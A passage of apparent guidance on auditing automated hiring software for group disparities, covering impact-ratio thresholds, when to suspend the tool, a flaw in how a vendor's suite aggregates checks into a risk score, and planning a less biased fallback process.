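- Stop if removing required qualifications doesn't reliably lower the score, because the employer then has no good reason to accept any gap between groups.
- Suspend the tool if the whole range for a real impact ratio is below 0.8, unless the employer has strong evidence that the score predicts good work and no equally effective alternative has a smaller gap.
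- If the range includes 0.8, set a deadline for more evidence. Until then, have people read applications near the cutoff and a random sample of the rest.

A ratio above 0.8 shouldn't end the inquiry if the gap is clear and affects many people. Good results for one group also shouldn't offset bad results for another. ManpowerGroup's suite combines its checks into a risk score, so a system that failed all nine measures for one altered version and passed everything else would score 0.10, which the suite labels "low risk".

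An employer that stops using the tool has to replace it with something. The human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment favoured white applicants, so going back to unaided recruiters could make the bias worse. The employer should therefore choose and test a fallback before it needs one. For example, it could keep using the software to extract facts, but switch off the ranking and have people assess applications with the names hidden.
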